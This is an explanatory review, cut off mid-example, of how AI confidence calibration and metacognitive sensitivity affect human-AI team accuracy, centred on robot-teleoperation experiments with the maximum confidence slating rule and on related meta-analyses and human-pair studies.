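# Poorly calibrated AI decision support and the performance of human-AI teams

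## What does it mean for an AI adviser to be calibrated, and how is a human-AI team judged?

An AI decision-support system recommends an answer or an action to a person, who usually makes the final decision. Radiologists use such systems to read scans, and researchers have tried them in urban search and rescue and in predicting whether a defendant will reoffend. Many of these systems attach a confidence score to each recommendation, and the person relies on that score when deciding whether to follow the advice. Calibration is how closely the stated confidence matches the share of answers that are correct. When calibration is poor, people tend to accept bad advice and reject good advice, and the team may perform worse than it could have, or even worse than the person or the AI alone.

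Nguyen, Colombatto and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Joint Human-AI Inference in Robot Missions*, simulated a rescue team's choice between two robots to send after survivors. The operator drives both robots through a narrow doorway. They look identical, but one reacts to the controls up to a tenth of a second later than the other. The operator names the more responsive robot and rates their confidence from 1 to 4, and then the AI does the same. Suppose the operator picks the left robot with a 2 and the AI picks the right one with a 4. The operator should switch if this AI's 4s are nearly always right. If the AI gives 4s to its mistakes as often as to its right answers, the rating doesn't help the operator decide, and the only guide left is how often the AI is right overall.

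### Two things a confidence score can get right

An AI is calibrated when people can read its confidence as a frequency. Of the answers that carry 70% confidence, 70% are right, and the same holds at every other level c:

P(right | confidence = c) = c

Overconfidence means that stated confidence lies above accuracy, as when only 75% of the answers at 90% confidence are right. Underconfidence is the reverse. (The same AI can be overconfident at the top of its scale and underconfident at the bottom.)

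The usual summary of these errors is the expected calibration error, or ECE. To compute it, sort the answers into groups with similar confidence, find the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and average the gaps, counting each group in proportion to its size:

ECE = Σ (nₘ / n) × |accuracyₘ − confidenceₘ|

Here nₘ is the number of answers in group m and n is the total. An early version, in *Binary Classifier Calibration* (2014), used ten groups. The formula takes absolute values, so an overconfident group cannot cancel out an underconfident one, but the ECE also doesn't show whether an AI is overconfident or underconfident. A reliability diagram shows this by plotting accuracy against confidence, with a calibrated model falling on the diagonal. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017) also describes a stricter measure for high-risk uses, the maximum calibration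 error, which is the largest gap between accuracy and confidence in any group.

These measures don't show whether the confidence score helps people tell good answers from bad ones. Psychologists who study how people judge their own performance have long treated that as a separate ability. In *How to measure metacognition*, Fleming and Lau (2014) distinguish metacognitive bias, a person's overall level of expressed confidence, from metacognitive sensitivity, how well that confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. Forecasters call the latter "discrimination" or "resolution".

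The common measure of metacognitive sensitivity is AUROC2. Pick one right answer and one wrong answer at random; AUROC2 is the chance that the right one carries the higher confidence, with ties counting as half:

AUROC2 = P(c_right > c_wrong) + ½ P(c_right = c_wrong)

An AUROC2 of 0.5 means that confidence carries no information about correctness, and 1 means that it separates right answers from wrong ones perfectly. To compute it from ratings, researchers choose a cut-off and treat every rating above it as "high confidence". They then calculate the share of right answers that got high confidence (the hit rate) and the share of wrong answers that did (the false-alarm rate). Moving the cut-off along the scale traces a curve of hits against false alarms, and AUROC2 is the area under that curve. As Li and Steyvers (2025) point out in *Beyond Accuracy*, this is not the ROC AUC used in machine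 learning, which measures how well a classifier separates positive from negative cases, such as the sick from the healthy.

AUROC2 uses only the ranking of the confidence scores, so adding five points to every score leaves it unchanged, and it cannot detect overconfidence. The accuracy of the answers also affects it, which makes it harder to compare AIs that differ in accuracy. Someone who guesses at random on a two-way task gets about half the answers right by luck and cannot tell which ones. Servajean and Servajean (2026), in *Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI*, therefore recommend a measure called meta-d′ for language models. It estimates how good at the task an ideal observer would have to be to produce the observed confidence ratings, and researchers can compare that estimate with the model's actual ability. Nguyen and colleagues avoided the problem more simply, by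 fixing their AI's accuracy at 70% and varying only its confidence.

The paper's term "confidence calibration" can mislead because it refers to what AUROC2 measures. The "poorly calibrated" AI in the experiment therefore has low metacognitive sensitivity. The experiment did not vary the ECE.

### Two AIs that are right equally often

An AI can be well calibrated without being sensitive, and the reverse is also possible. Suppose two AIs are each right on 70% of cases. The first gives 70% confidence to every answer, which makes it calibrated, but its confidence does not help anyone tell its right answers from its wrong ones. The second gives 90% confidence to its right answers and 80% to its wrong ones. Its confidence separates the two perfectly but is poorly calibrated, because the answers given 80% confidence are always wrong.

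| | Stated confidence | Share of cases | Share of these that are right | Gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Constant AI | 70% | 100% | 70% | 0 |
| Sorting AI | 90% | 70% | 100% | 10 points |
| Sorting AI | 80% | 30% | 0% | 80 points |

The constant AI has an ECE of 0, while the sorting AI has a very poor ECE of 0.70 × 0.10 + 0.30 × 0.80 = 0.31. The sorting AI does better on AUROC2, scoring 1 because it always gives right answers higher confidence than wrong ones. The constant AI scores 0.5 because every comparison between one of its right answers and one of its wrong answers is a tie.

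Suppose each AI has a human partner who is right on 60% of cases, cannot tell which ones, and makes errors unrelated to the AI's. With the constant AI, the partner can do no better than follow every recommendation, for an accuracy of 70%. With the sorting AI, a partner who knows the pattern can follow recommendations made with 90% confidence and answer alone when the confidence is 80%, for an accuracy of 0.70 + 0.30 × 0.60 = 0.88. If there are only two options, as with the two robots, the partner can be right every time by instead choosing the opposite of each recommendation made with 80% confidence.

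The sorting AI's advantage depends on the person knowing the pattern. A newcomer who takes the numbers at face value sees that 90% and 80% both beat 60%, and so follows the AI every time. That brings the pair back to 70% and removes the whole advantage. The ECE therefore matters, because it measures how badly a trusting reader will misread the score. Servajean and Servajean give a starker example, a respondent who reports 100% when right and 99% when wrong. Most people would ignore that one-point difference, although it fully separates the right answers from the wrong ones.

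Relabelling would fix the sorting AI's scores. If it showed 100% wherever it now reports 90%, and 0% wherever it now reports 80%, its ECE would fall to 0, its AUROC2 would stay at 1, and even the newcomer would reach 88%. Relabelling can't help the constant AI, because it gives every answer the same score. Li and Steyvers draw the same distinction for real systems, noting that developers can often correct calibration after training, but that improving sensitivity typically requires changing the model or how they train it. The alternative is to leave the scores alone and let people learn the pattern, and *Learning to Trust* (2026) reports an experiment on whether they can.

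Real AIs lie between these extremes, and Li and Steyvers derived how much a well-informed partner gains from them. Their partner has a fixed accuracy h and follows the AI only above a switch point, the level of stated confidence at which the AI's true accuracy equals h. Write θ for the AI's accuracy and d for the distance between its average confidence when right and when wrong, in standard deviations (on a log-odds scale). The accuracy of the pair is then

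h × [θ Φ(r) + (1 − θ) Φ(r + d)] + θ × [1 − Φ(r)], where r = (logit h − logit θ) / d − d / 2

Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, logit p is ln(p / (1 − p)), and AUROC2 equals Φ(d / √2). The first term covers the cases below the switch point, where the person answers and is right with probability h. The second term covers the cases above it where the AI is right. The formula doesn't include calibration because this partner already knows how likely the AI is to be right at each score.

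If a person is right 60% of the time and an AI 70%, the formula gives a team accuracy of 71% when AUROC2 is 0.65 and 78% when it is 0.85. Nguyen and colleagues found that human operators in the robot task had an average AUROC2 of 0.65 and a maximum of 0.85. At 0.65, even a perfectly informed partner gains about one percentage point over always following the AI.

### Three ways to join a human and an AI

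In the cases so far, the person hears the AI's advice and then decides. *Human-AI Teaming Through the Lens of Calibration* (Nalisnick, Qian and colleagues, 2026) calls this assistance, and it is by far the most popular arrangement. The paper distinguishes it from combination, in which a rule merges the person's answer with the AI's, and from delegation, in which a rule assigns each case to one or the other. Astronomers have used combination to identify supernovae, merging volunteers' classifications with a neural network's. Online platforms use delegation for moderation, with a model handling the obvious violations and passing ambiguous posts to a human moderator.

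The most important rule here for combining answers is maximum confidence slating (MCS), in which both partners state their confidence and the team adopts the more confident answer. The rule comes from research on pairs of people, who did better together than either did alone at spotting an odd target in briefly shown images. In *Group Decision-Making in Robot Teleoperation*, Nguyen, Fleming and colleagues (2025) applied it to human operators choosing between two robots. They matched the records of 80 people into 3,160 virtual pairs. When the two members of a pair disagreed, the more confident answer was right more often than the better member's answer, although the gain shrank as the difference in skill grew.

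MCS makes the final choice instead of the person, which removes the risk that the person misjudges the advice. It also compares the two numbers without adjusting them. If the sorting AI is paired with a person who correctly reports 60% every time, MCS picks the AI on every case, just as the newcomer did. For the rule to work, a given number has to mean roughly the same thing from both partners, and Peng, Garg and Kleinberg (2024) proved in *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration* that even this doesn't guarantee success.

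### What a degraded team falls short of

The claim that poor calibration hurts the team is ambiguous without a stated comparison. The four natural comparisons are the human alone, the AI alone, the better of those two, and the same AI with better confidence scores.

The example of the newcomer with the sorting AI shows how much these comparisons can differ. The pair scores 70%, ten points above the human alone, so the AI helped. But the AI alone also scores 70%, so the human added nothing and the pair fails to beat its better member. The pair's score is also 18 points below what the same person would reach with the same AI after relabelling. Only this last comparison isolates the accuracy lost to poor calibration, and an experimenter can make it only by giving people two versions of the confidence score while holding the AI's accuracy fixed.

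The demanding standard in this literature is complementarity: a team that is more accurate than the human alone and also more accurate than the AI alone. Ferrario, Facchini and Durán (2026), in *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions*, write it as a condition on errors,

L_team < min(L_human, L_AI)

where L is the average loss, for instance the error rate. (Some researchers also count a tie with the better member.) Ferrario and colleagues have several complaints about it as a gold standard. Nobody can check it without knowing the right answers, so it is no help at the moment of decision. It ignores the size of the gain and what the gain cost in time and effort. And two hopeless partners can achieve it just by being slightly less hopeless together. These are fair points, but the standard does answer a practical question. If accuracy is all that matters and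 the team can't beat its better member, why not use the better member?

The law or ordinary caution may require a person to make the decision, in which case the team's performance should be compared with that of the human alone.

### How often teams beat their better member

On average, human-AI teams perform better than humans alone but worse than the better of the human and the AI. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 effect sizes from 106 experiments in 74 papers published between January 2020 and June 2023. It reports each result as Hedges' g, the difference between two average scores in units of standard deviation, corrected for small samples. The teams' g was 0.64 against the human alone (95% confidence interval 0.53 to 0.74) and −0.23 against the better of the human and the AI (95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07). On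 tasks where people chose among fixed options, the kind relevant to an AI adviser, the second figure was −0.27.

The average combines two opposite results. Teams outperformed both the human alone and the AI alone when the human was the better of the two (g = 0.46), but did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (g = −0.54). Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with two tasks from one set of experiments, in both of which the AI was 73% accurate. People sorting fake hotel reviews from real ones scored 55% alone and 69% with the AI, which was still below the AI's own score. People classifying birds scored 81% alone and 90% with the AI. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at knowing when to trust themselves. This is plausible, but the meta-analysis did not test it.

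The same team has since repeated the analysis for generative AI. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) used AI agents to find the studies and extract the data. The October 2026 run covers 1,955 effect sizes from 420 papers, with almost no overlap with the earlier set. Teams again did better than the human alone (g = 0.53) but worse than the better of the human or the AI alone (g = −0.35, interval −0.52 to −0.18). The second figure rests on only 171 effect sizes, because few experimenters measured the AI by itself. Its interval overlaps the earlier one, so the difference does not show that teams have got worse. In both syntheses, results vary so much between experiments that the averages are poor predictors of how any particular team will perform.

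We can't tell from the meta-analyses how much of the shortfall is due to bad confidence scores. The 2024 analysis found no significant difference between experiments that displayed the AI's confidence and those that didn't, but this leaves open whether the scores were accurate and whether participants had a chance to learn how reliable they were. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) reports a re-analysis of the same 74 papers. Most of the experiments lacked features that help people learn, such as telling them afterwards whether an answer was right, so most participants had little chance to learn how far to trust the AI. Experiments that gave such feedback showed somewhat better team results, though the evidence is tentative.

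People made the final decision in more than 95% of the systems in the 2024 data, but a rule could make it instead. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) tested several rules that choose between a human answer and an AI answer by confidence, including one that takes whichever has the higher confidence. The study recalibrated both sets of confidence scores before applying any rule. The AI was GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2025, and the questions ranged from graduate-level science to spotting deception. The AI alone scored 68.9%, and selection by confidence scored 69.3%. A perfect selector would have scored about 78%, because on 8.9% of the questions the AI was wrong and the humans were right. The rules could not identify those questions because the AI's confidence was similar on its right and wrong answers.

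## What happened when robot operators were paired with a poorly calibrated AI?

Nguyen and colleagues deliberately paired some robot operators with a poorly calibrated AI, whose confidence was almost the same on its right and wrong answers. Other operators worked with an AI that was right just as often but whose confidence better indicated when it was right. Poor calibration removed nearly all of the gain from combining operator and AI. The experiment does not show that the operators would have done better on their own, so the results support a narrower conclusion than the abstract's claim that pairing people with the poorly calibrated AI "hurts performance instead of helping the team".

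### Two AIs with the same accuracy

Participants did the two-robot task in an online simulator. The starting position and the doorway varied, giving 24 combinations. After seeing the AI's choice and rating, participants could change their own answer. Each person completed 100 trials, which took about an hour.

The software adjusted the difficulty to the person. Two right answers in a row shrank the difference in delay between the robots by 20 milliseconds, and one wrong answer widened it by the same amount. Psychologists call this a staircase, and it keeps everyone right about 70% of the time. The AI was also right 70% of the time, so neither partner was generally better than the other. (This turns out to limit what the experiment could show.)

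Nguyen and colleagues took the AI's confidence ratings from 100 other people who had done the task without an AI, rather than from a trained model. At each level of difficulty, they separated the ratings people gave to their right answers from the ratings they gave to their wrong ones. If the AI made a mistake when the delays differed by 60 milliseconds, the researchers drew its rating at random from those that people had given to their own mistakes at 60 milliseconds. One version of the AI used ratings from people with an AUROC2 of at least 0.65, and the other used ratings from people with an AUROC2 of at most 0.55, little better than chance.

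"High-sensitivity" and "low-sensitivity" would be more precise labels for the paper's "well-calibrated" and "poorly calibrated" AIs. Expected calibration error isn't defined here because a rating of 3 out of 4 isn't a probability.

Operators were randomly assigned to one AI or the other, so the experiment can test cause and effect, and because the AIs were equally accurate, a difference in accuracy can't explain the result. But the AIs may have differed in overall confidence as well as sensitivity, because choosing people by AUROC2 does not control for their average confidence.

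Nguyen and colleagues kept 80 of the 100 participants, dropping anyone who was right less than 65% of the time or gave the same rating on more than 95 trials. That left 42 people with the high-sensitivity AI and 38 with the low-sensitivity one.

### What the operators and the confidence rule did

The researchers looked at two ways of choosing a final answer. In one, the operator decided after seeing the AI's advice. The other, maximum confidence slating (MCS), took the answer with the higher confidence rating.

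| | High-sensitivity AI | Low-sensitivity AI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Operators | 42 | 38 |
| Changes from a wrong answer to a right one | 42.5% | 28.4% |
| Changes from a right answer to a wrong one | 11.0% | 25.6% |
| Accuracy under MCS | 74.95% | 70.47% |

Nguyen and colleagues describe the percentages in the two middle rows as shares of all the changes that operators made. With only two robots to choose from, every change either corrects a mistake or spoils a right answer, so the two rows should add up to 100% in each column. They add up to only 53.5% and 54.0%. Perhaps the researchers averaged over participants and counted people who never changed an answer as zero in both rows, or perhaps they counted changes of confidence as changes. In either case, the ratio between the rows is still meaningful. About 80% of the switches were improvements with the high-sensitivity AI, compared with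 about 53% with the low-sensitivity AI.

The paper gives the accuracy of MCS as 74.95% with the high-sensitivity AI, but also as 64.28% in a comparison with operators who made the final choice themselves, who reached 60.24%. The 64.28% and 60.24% figures probably cover only the trials on which operator and AI disagreed, since the paper's other comparison of MCS with operators is limited to those trials.

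Simple arithmetic supports this reading. Suppose that operator and AI are each right on 70% of trials and that their errors are unrelated. Both are right on 49% of trials, both are wrong on 9%, and they disagree on the remaining 42%. If MCS settles 64.28% of the disagreements correctly, its accuracy over all trials is

0.49 + 0.42 × 0.643 = 0.76

which is close to the reported 74.95%. (The degrees of freedom in the paper's tests suggest that the partners disagreed on about 30% of trials, which would give 74%.) The same arithmetic can be run backwards for the low-sensitivity AI. To end up at 70.47% overall, MCS must have settled only 51% or 52% of the disagreements correctly, which is about what a coin would do.

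If this is right, operators with the high-sensitivity AI resolved disagreements better than a coin flip would have, but about four percentage points worse than MCS. The two ratings gave them the information they needed, but they didn't make full use of it.

MCS also beat a Thompson sampling bandit (t(4828) = 4.74, p < 0.001), an algorithm that keeps a running estimate of how often each partner has been right and tends to pick the one with the better record. Both partners were right about 70% of the time, so their records gave the bandit almost no basis for choosing between them. This setting favoured MCS, which uses confidence, because confidence varies more from trial to trial than a track record does. A bandit would have done better if one partner had been clearly stronger.

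Nguyen and colleagues also asked whether operators made better final choices when their ratings resembled the AI's. For each operator, they used the Jensen-Shannon divergence to compare how often the person and the AI gave each of the four ratings. The divergence is 0 when two distributions are identical and grows as they become more different. Operators whose ratings differed more from the AI's tended to be less accurate (r² = 0.183, p < 0.001), and this difference accounts for about 18% of the variation in accuracy between operators.

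This relationship is hard to interpret because the regression pools people who had the high-sensitivity AI with those who had the other one, so some of it may reflect which AI a person had. Resemblance is also not useful in itself, since two partners who answer every trial with a 4 match perfectly but learn nothing from each other's ratings.

### How a confident mistake beats a correct operator

When two partners disagree about two robots, exactly one of them is right. MCS gets the trial right if that partner gave the higher rating. If a coin settles the ties, the accuracy of MCS on disagreements is therefore

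P(c_right > c_wrong) + ½ P(c_right = c_wrong)

This is the formula for AUROC2, except that the two ratings come from different partners answering the same question. The similarity explains why MCS depends so heavily on metacognitive sensitivity, and why the figure of 64% is close to the AUROC2 of a typical operator.

Suppose an operator correctly picks the robot on the left with a rating of 2, while the AI wrongly picks the one on the right. A high-sensitivity AI tends to give its mistakes low ratings, so there is a decent chance that it reports a 1 and the operator's answer stands. A low-sensitivity AI gives its mistakes a 4 about as often as it gives its correct answers a 4, and whenever it does so here, MCS discards the operator's correct answer. This can happen even if the operator's confidence is sensible, because MCS cannot discount ratings from a partner whose ratings are barely related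 to its accuracy.

This can go wrong only up to a point. Suppose that the AI wins a share w of the disagreements, and that who wins has nothing to do with who is right. If the AI is right with probability θ and the operator with probability h, the accuracy of the team is

w × θ + (1 − w) × h

When confidence ratings are unrelated to correctness, the team's accuracy lies between that of its two members. If the operator is right 80% of the time, the AI is right 70% of the time, and each wins half the disagreements, the team is right 75% of the time, so the operator would have done better alone. If both are right 70% of the time, the team is also right 70% of the time, no matter how often each one wins. A team can do worse than both of its members only if wrong answers carry higher confidence ratings than right ones.

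### Was the team worse off?

The comparison between the two AIs is the strongest result. MCS was 4.5 percentage points less accurate with the low-sensitivity AI, even though the two AIs were equally accurate by design. The paper's tests appear to treat each trial as a separate observation, although each person contributed many, which makes the p-values too small. This probably doesn't matter here, because with about 40 people in each group and 100 trials per person, chance alone would produce differences of around one point.

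The team did not do visibly worse than the operator alone. The staircase kept operators' accuracy near 70%, and MCS with the low-sensitivity AI scored 70.47%. When operators made the final choice, they corrected mistakes slightly more often than they changed right answers to wrong ones (28.4% against 25.6%). The paper reports a margin of about 4.5 points for each of these figures, so the advice may have helped a little, hurt a little or had no effect.

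Nguyen and colleagues also compared MCS with the better member of each pair. They matched the low-sensitivity AI with the records of all the operators who had faced the same difference in delay, then compared MCS with whichever partner had the higher accuracy. They report that the better partner "slightly outperformed" MCS, with t(1716) = −1.15 and p < 0.001. Those two numbers can't both be right, because a t of −1.15 with that many observations corresponds to a p of about 0.25, which is no evidence of a difference. For p to fall below 0.001, the absolute value of t would have to exceed about 3.3. One of the figures may be a misprint, but as printed the test does not support the claim that the team fell short of its better member.

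So the word "hurts" is too strong, unless it means that the team did worse than it would have with a more informative AI. *IS CONFIDENCE ALL YOU NEED?* (Nguyen, Bhattacharyya and colleagues, 2025), a workshop version of the study, makes the more careful claim that a poorly calibrated AI is more likely to steer people towards harmful changes of mind. The figures in the later paper support this.

The design made a stronger result unlikely. Because the experiment held both partners near 70% accuracy, uninformative confidence could not lower the team's accuracy much below that. The experiment did not pair skilled operators with a weaker but equally confident AI, which would have been a better test for real harm under MCS.

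### When both partners were people

In their earlier study of virtual human pairs, Nguyen and colleagues did find pairs that performed worse than their better member. MCS performed better on average, but the result depended on whose confidence it used. To show this, they selected 25 people with an AUROC2 above 0.65 and 26 with an AUROC2 below 0.55.

| Metacognitive sensitivity of the two partners | Virtual pairs | More accurate on disagreements | Test |
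| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Both high | 288 | MCS | t(574) = 1.39 |
| Both low | 242 | Better member | t(482) = 6.08 |
| One high, one low | 264 | MCS | t(526) = 10.86 |

When neither partner's confidence was a good guide to accuracy, the team would have done better to ignore confidence and follow the more accurate partner, as the weighted average above predicts for partners of unequal skill.

The mixed pairs did well, so one informative partner seems to be enough for the rule to work. When that person gives a 4, their answer usually wins and is usually right. They are least reliable when they give a 1, and the decision then goes to their partner. The human-AI experiment resembled these mixed pairs more than the pairs of two poor judges, since the low-sensitivity AI worked with operators of every kind. That may be another reason it produced no clear shortfall.

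The table also contains the same kind of slip as the later paper. Nguyen and colleagues report p < 0.0001 for the pairs with two good judges, but a t of 1.39 implies a p of about 0.17. The advantage of MCS in those pairs is therefore uncertain, even though that is where one would most expect the rule to work.

All three rows should be read with caution because the pairs are not independent. The 242 pairs of poor judges come from 26 people, so one unusual person can appear in as many as 25 pairs, yet the tests treat every pair as independent. Each pair also had little data, since the paper counts 1,932 disagreements across all 3,160 virtual pairs, or less than one per pair on average. The shortfall for poor judges is probably real, because a t of 6.08 is large, but it is less certain than one would conclude from the p-value.

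The gain from MCS also tended to be smaller when the partners' skills differed more (r = −0.48). When their success rates differed by more than eight percentage points, MCS did worse than the better partner. Eight points is a small gap for a human-AI team. In the hotel-review experiment, the gap was 18 points.

Nguyen and colleagues also report that pairs gained more from MCS when their joint AUROC2 was higher. They calculated joint AUROC2 from the trials on which the partners disagreed, so it measures nearly the same thing as the accuracy of MCS on those trials. The correlation therefore mostly reflects how the measure was calculated and adds little evidence.

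### Where the rule came from

The idea of using confidence to decide between two people's answers goes back to *Optimally interacting minds* (Bahrami, Olsen and colleagues, 2010). Pairs of people watched two very brief displays, and each person privately chose the one they thought contained a faint odd target. If they disagreed, they talked it over and gave a joint answer.

Bahrami and colleagues measured each person's skill by how sharply their answers changed as the target became easier to see. (They call this sensitivity, but it is sensitivity to the target and not metacognitive sensitivity.) They then worked out how skilled a pair should be under different assumptions about what the partners tell each other. If partners share only how confident they are, the most a pair can achieve is

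s_pair = (s₁ + s₂) / √2

where s₁ and s₂ are the skills of the two partners. Two equally skilled people together reach about 1.41 times the skill of either one. As one partner gets weaker the benefit shrinks, and it disappears when the weaker partner has less than √2 − 1, or about 41%, of the stronger partner's skill. Below that point the pair does worse than the stronger partner alone, even if both report their confidence accurately.

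The experiments matched this formula well. Among 15 pairs with similar skill, the pair clearly beat its better member. In a second experiment, the researchers secretly added visual noise to one partner's display on some trials, and most of the pairs that this pushed below the 41% line did worse than their better member. In a third, partners could share only their choices. They learned the right answer after each trial, so they could work out who was generally more reliable, but the pairs no longer beat their better member. In the fourth, partners could talk but never learned the right answers, and the pairs again beat their better member. Pairs benefited from knowing how sure each partner was on a given trial, which a track record doesn't reveal.

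These pairs talked to each other and made their own choices. In *When Are Two Heads Better than One and Why?*, Koriat (2012) removed the conversation. He had 38 people do the same visual task alone, matched them into 19 virtual pairs with similar accuracy, and took the more confident answer on every trial. He called this maximum confidence slating. It was right 69.9% of the time, against 67.8% for the better member, and it did better in 18 of the 19 pairs. Adding a third person raised accuracy to 71.9%.

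Koriat then found that the rule fails badly on deceptive items, which most people get wrong. He deliberately included such items in other tasks, where people judged which of two irregular lines was longer or which of two shapes was larger. On the items that most people got right, MCS was again more accurate than the better member (85.9% against 82.5%). On the deceptive items, MCS was right only 19.9% of the time, compared with 26.6% for the better member and 25.2% for the worse member. Taking the less confident answer would have worked best on these items, at 31.9%.

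Koriat's explanation is that people are more confident in popular answers. They are surer of an answer when most of the considerations that come to mind favour it, and the same considerations come to mind for most people. These usually favour the correct answer, but when they don't, the people who are wrong are the more confident ones. For example, if two people are asked whether the capital of Australia is Canberra or Sydney, the surer one is more likely to be wrong. Koriat (2015) developed this explanation into the amplification hypothesis in *When Two Heads Are Better than One*. *How trait confidence and communication shape dyadic decision outcomes and confidence matching* describes real pairs who keep trusting confidence when it misleads them.

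This is the only situation so far in which a team does worse than both of its members. The teleoperation experiment could not have reproduced it, because the AI's ratings depended on how hard the trial was and whether its own answer was right, not on anything that might have fooled the operator on that trial. A real AI that learned from human judgements, or that works from the same misleading camera image as the operator, might make the same mistake as the operator and be just as confident.

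People may be able to discount a partner whose confidence is uninformative, which the MCS rule can't do. *Does interaction matter?* (Bang, Fusaroli and colleagues, 2014) compared MCS with the joint decisions of 29 real pairs on the same kind of visual task. When the partners were similarly skilled, MCS did as well as the real pairs. When the weaker partner had less than about 80% of the stronger one's skill, the real pairs did better, and below about 60% MCS did worse than the stronger partner alone. The real pairs tended to side with whichever partner's confidence was the better guide to accuracy, and this accounted for about 30% of the variation in whose answer prevailed.

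That seems to conflict with the teleoperation result, where MCS beat the operators. Several differences could explain this. Bang and colleagues' participants all knew their partners beforehand, and they learned the right answer after every trial. The procedure that Nguyen and colleagues describe includes no such feedback, so their operators had little basis for judging whether to trust the AI's 4s. However, the pairs in Bahrami and colleagues' fourth experiment still benefited without feedback. People may be better at reading another person's confidence than a number on a screen, but neither study tests that.

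Bang and colleagues also tried MCS with and without a correction, used earlier by Koriat, that gives both partners' confidence ratings the same average and spread. The correction slightly helped similar partners and slightly hurt dissimilar ones. It would keep an AI's answers from being chosen just because its ratings are always high, but it wouldn't make those ratings any more informative about which answers are right.

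### Robots that report their own ability

Robot operators often have to decide whether to let the robot drive itself. Conlon, Szafir and Ahmed (2022) studied this decision with 155 online participants in *Investigating the Effects of Robot Proficiency Self-Assessment on Trust and Performance*. Participants guided a simulated robot across a grid with hidden obstacles and could switch between driving it themselves and letting it drive. The task ended if the robot fell into a crater. Each move made by hand cost participants a little of their bonus, which gave them a reason to let the robot drive when they thought it could do so well enough.

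Before some tasks, the robot reported its confidence in reaching the goal on a five-step scale from "very bad" to "very good". For one group, the report came from 100 simulated runs of the task. For the other, the software picked a label at random. Both groups also did some tasks without a report.

The simulation-based reports reduced failures compared with no report (χ²(2, N = 904) = 19.8, p < 0.0001). The paper describes the effect as moderate, with a Cramér's V of 0.22, but the printed χ² and sample size give a V of about 0.15, which is small. People also gave up on more tasks when they had a report, perhaps because they learned from a pessimistic report that the task was hard. Their stated trust in the robot hardly changed, with no significant increase on either trust scale.

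Conlon and colleagues also measured how the driving was shared, on a scale from −1 (the person makes every move) to +1 (the robot does). People drove more when the robot reported low confidence and left more of the driving to the robot when it reported high confidence. They tended to do this whether or not the report was accurate.

This is direct evidence that operators act on a machine's stated confidence without knowing whether it is reliable. Conlon and colleagues left the random reports out of their analysis of failures, so we don't know how much harm those reports did or whether they were worse than no reports at all. The accurate, or "informed", reports may also have been flawed for some participants, whose robot made half of its moves at random. The simulations behind the reports used the robot's normal driving policy, so if the paper describes the procedure completely, the reports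 these participants saw were overconfident.

People don't always act on information about an AI's reliability. In *Adaptive trust calibration for human-AI collaboration*, people inspected roads for potholes with a simulated drone, either by eye or by leaving the job to the drone's software. When the weather turned bad, an indicator showed that the software had become much less reliable. People who had only the indicator kept using the software, although they would have done better by eye. Those who got an extra prompt when they seemed to trust the software too much were better at telling potholes from harmless patches of road, though their overall accuracy was not significantly higher. The robot's reports came in a sentence before the task began, whereas the drone's indicator changed while people were busy with the task, which might explain why only the first group acted on the information.

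### Pilots and changing confidence

McGuirl and Sarter (2006) made a cleaner comparison between confidence that varies from case to case and a single overall figure, in a study of pilots using a decision aid for in-flight icing. According to *Effects of reliability indicators on usage, acceptance and preference*, pilots who saw the aid's confidence updated as conditions changed made more accurate decisions than pilots who saw only its overall reliability. Unlike the overall figure or the constant AI's 70%, the updated values gave pilots a way to tell when the aid was likely to be wrong.

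*Effects of Probabilistic Risk Situation Awareness Tool (RSAT)* addresses the related question of how much people gain as a probabilistic aid becomes more accurate. Participants judged the risk of meeting dangerous weather along a flight path, with tools of differing accuracy. The study scored their probability estimates by the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event occurs, 0 if it doesn't). The most accurate tool cut this error by 41% compared with no tool. A baseline version, closer to what current weather forecasts can deliver, cut it by 7%.

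Even with the best tool, the operators' own estimates were much less well calibrated than the tool's, so the operators picked up only part of its calibration. The paper recommends similar research with pilots before anyone puts such tools into cockpits.

### When confidence controls the robot directly

Some newer teleoperation systems use the machine's confidence to steer without first asking the operator to assess it. In *Confidence-based Intent Prediction for Teleoperation in Bimanual Robotic Suturing* (2025), a surgical robot estimates where the surgeon is trying to go and blends that estimate with its own target. A confidence factor, λ, sets how much each one counts. When λ is near 0, the robot mostly follows the surgeon, and when λ is 1, it ignores the surgeon's input.

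This does gradually what MCS does in a single step, and it has the same weakness. If λ is high when the robot's target is wrong, the robot pulls the needle away from the surgeon's correct target. The surgeon may also have less time to notice the error than someone choosing between two answers on a screen.

*Capability-Aware Arbitration for Semantic Intent-Based Shared Control* (2026) describes a robot that uses a vision-language model, an AI that works with images and text, to guess which task the operator intends. Because such models may be overconfident or underconfident, the system adjusts the model's confidence using separate test data before relying on it. The system also combines evidence over time, since a single guess can change with the camera view or the operator's hand movements.

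Feng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *TELE-TRAVERSABILITY*, a survey of remotely driven ground robots, argue that such systems should show the operator how confident they are and flag likely disagreements. They also propose scoring systems on how closely the robot's assessment of which ground is safe to cross matches the operator's. A closer match would make the vehicle more pleasant to drive, but the operator and robot could still both be confident that unsafe ground is safe.

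An operator's confidence may be as unreliable as the robot's. *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention* (2026) tested 27 people who watched a robot explore and stepped in when they thought it needed help. Among the 19 who rated their confidence, novices averaged 7.0 and experts 6.8, while people with intermediate experience averaged only 4.2. The groups were very small, with five to seven people in each. In some scenarios, the novices' interventions left the robot doing worse than when it explored alone. A rule like MCS would still treat a novice's 7 the same as an expert's, and a more sensitive AI would only partly make up for that.

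## How do overconfident and underconfident AI change people's decisions?

An overconfident AI leads people to accept more of its wrong advice, and an underconfident AI leads them to reject more of its correct advice. Researchers call accepting wrong advice "misuse" and rejecting correct advice "disuse." *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) uses the terms "over-reliance" and "under-reliance" instead. Misuse can leave people worse off than if they had worked alone, while disuse mostly means they miss out on help.

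### How a wrong number leads to a wrong choice

Suppose a person knows they have a 65% chance of being right on a question with two possible answers. The AI picks the other answer and displays 75% confidence, so the person switches. But the AI is overconfident, and is right only 55% of the time on questions like this.

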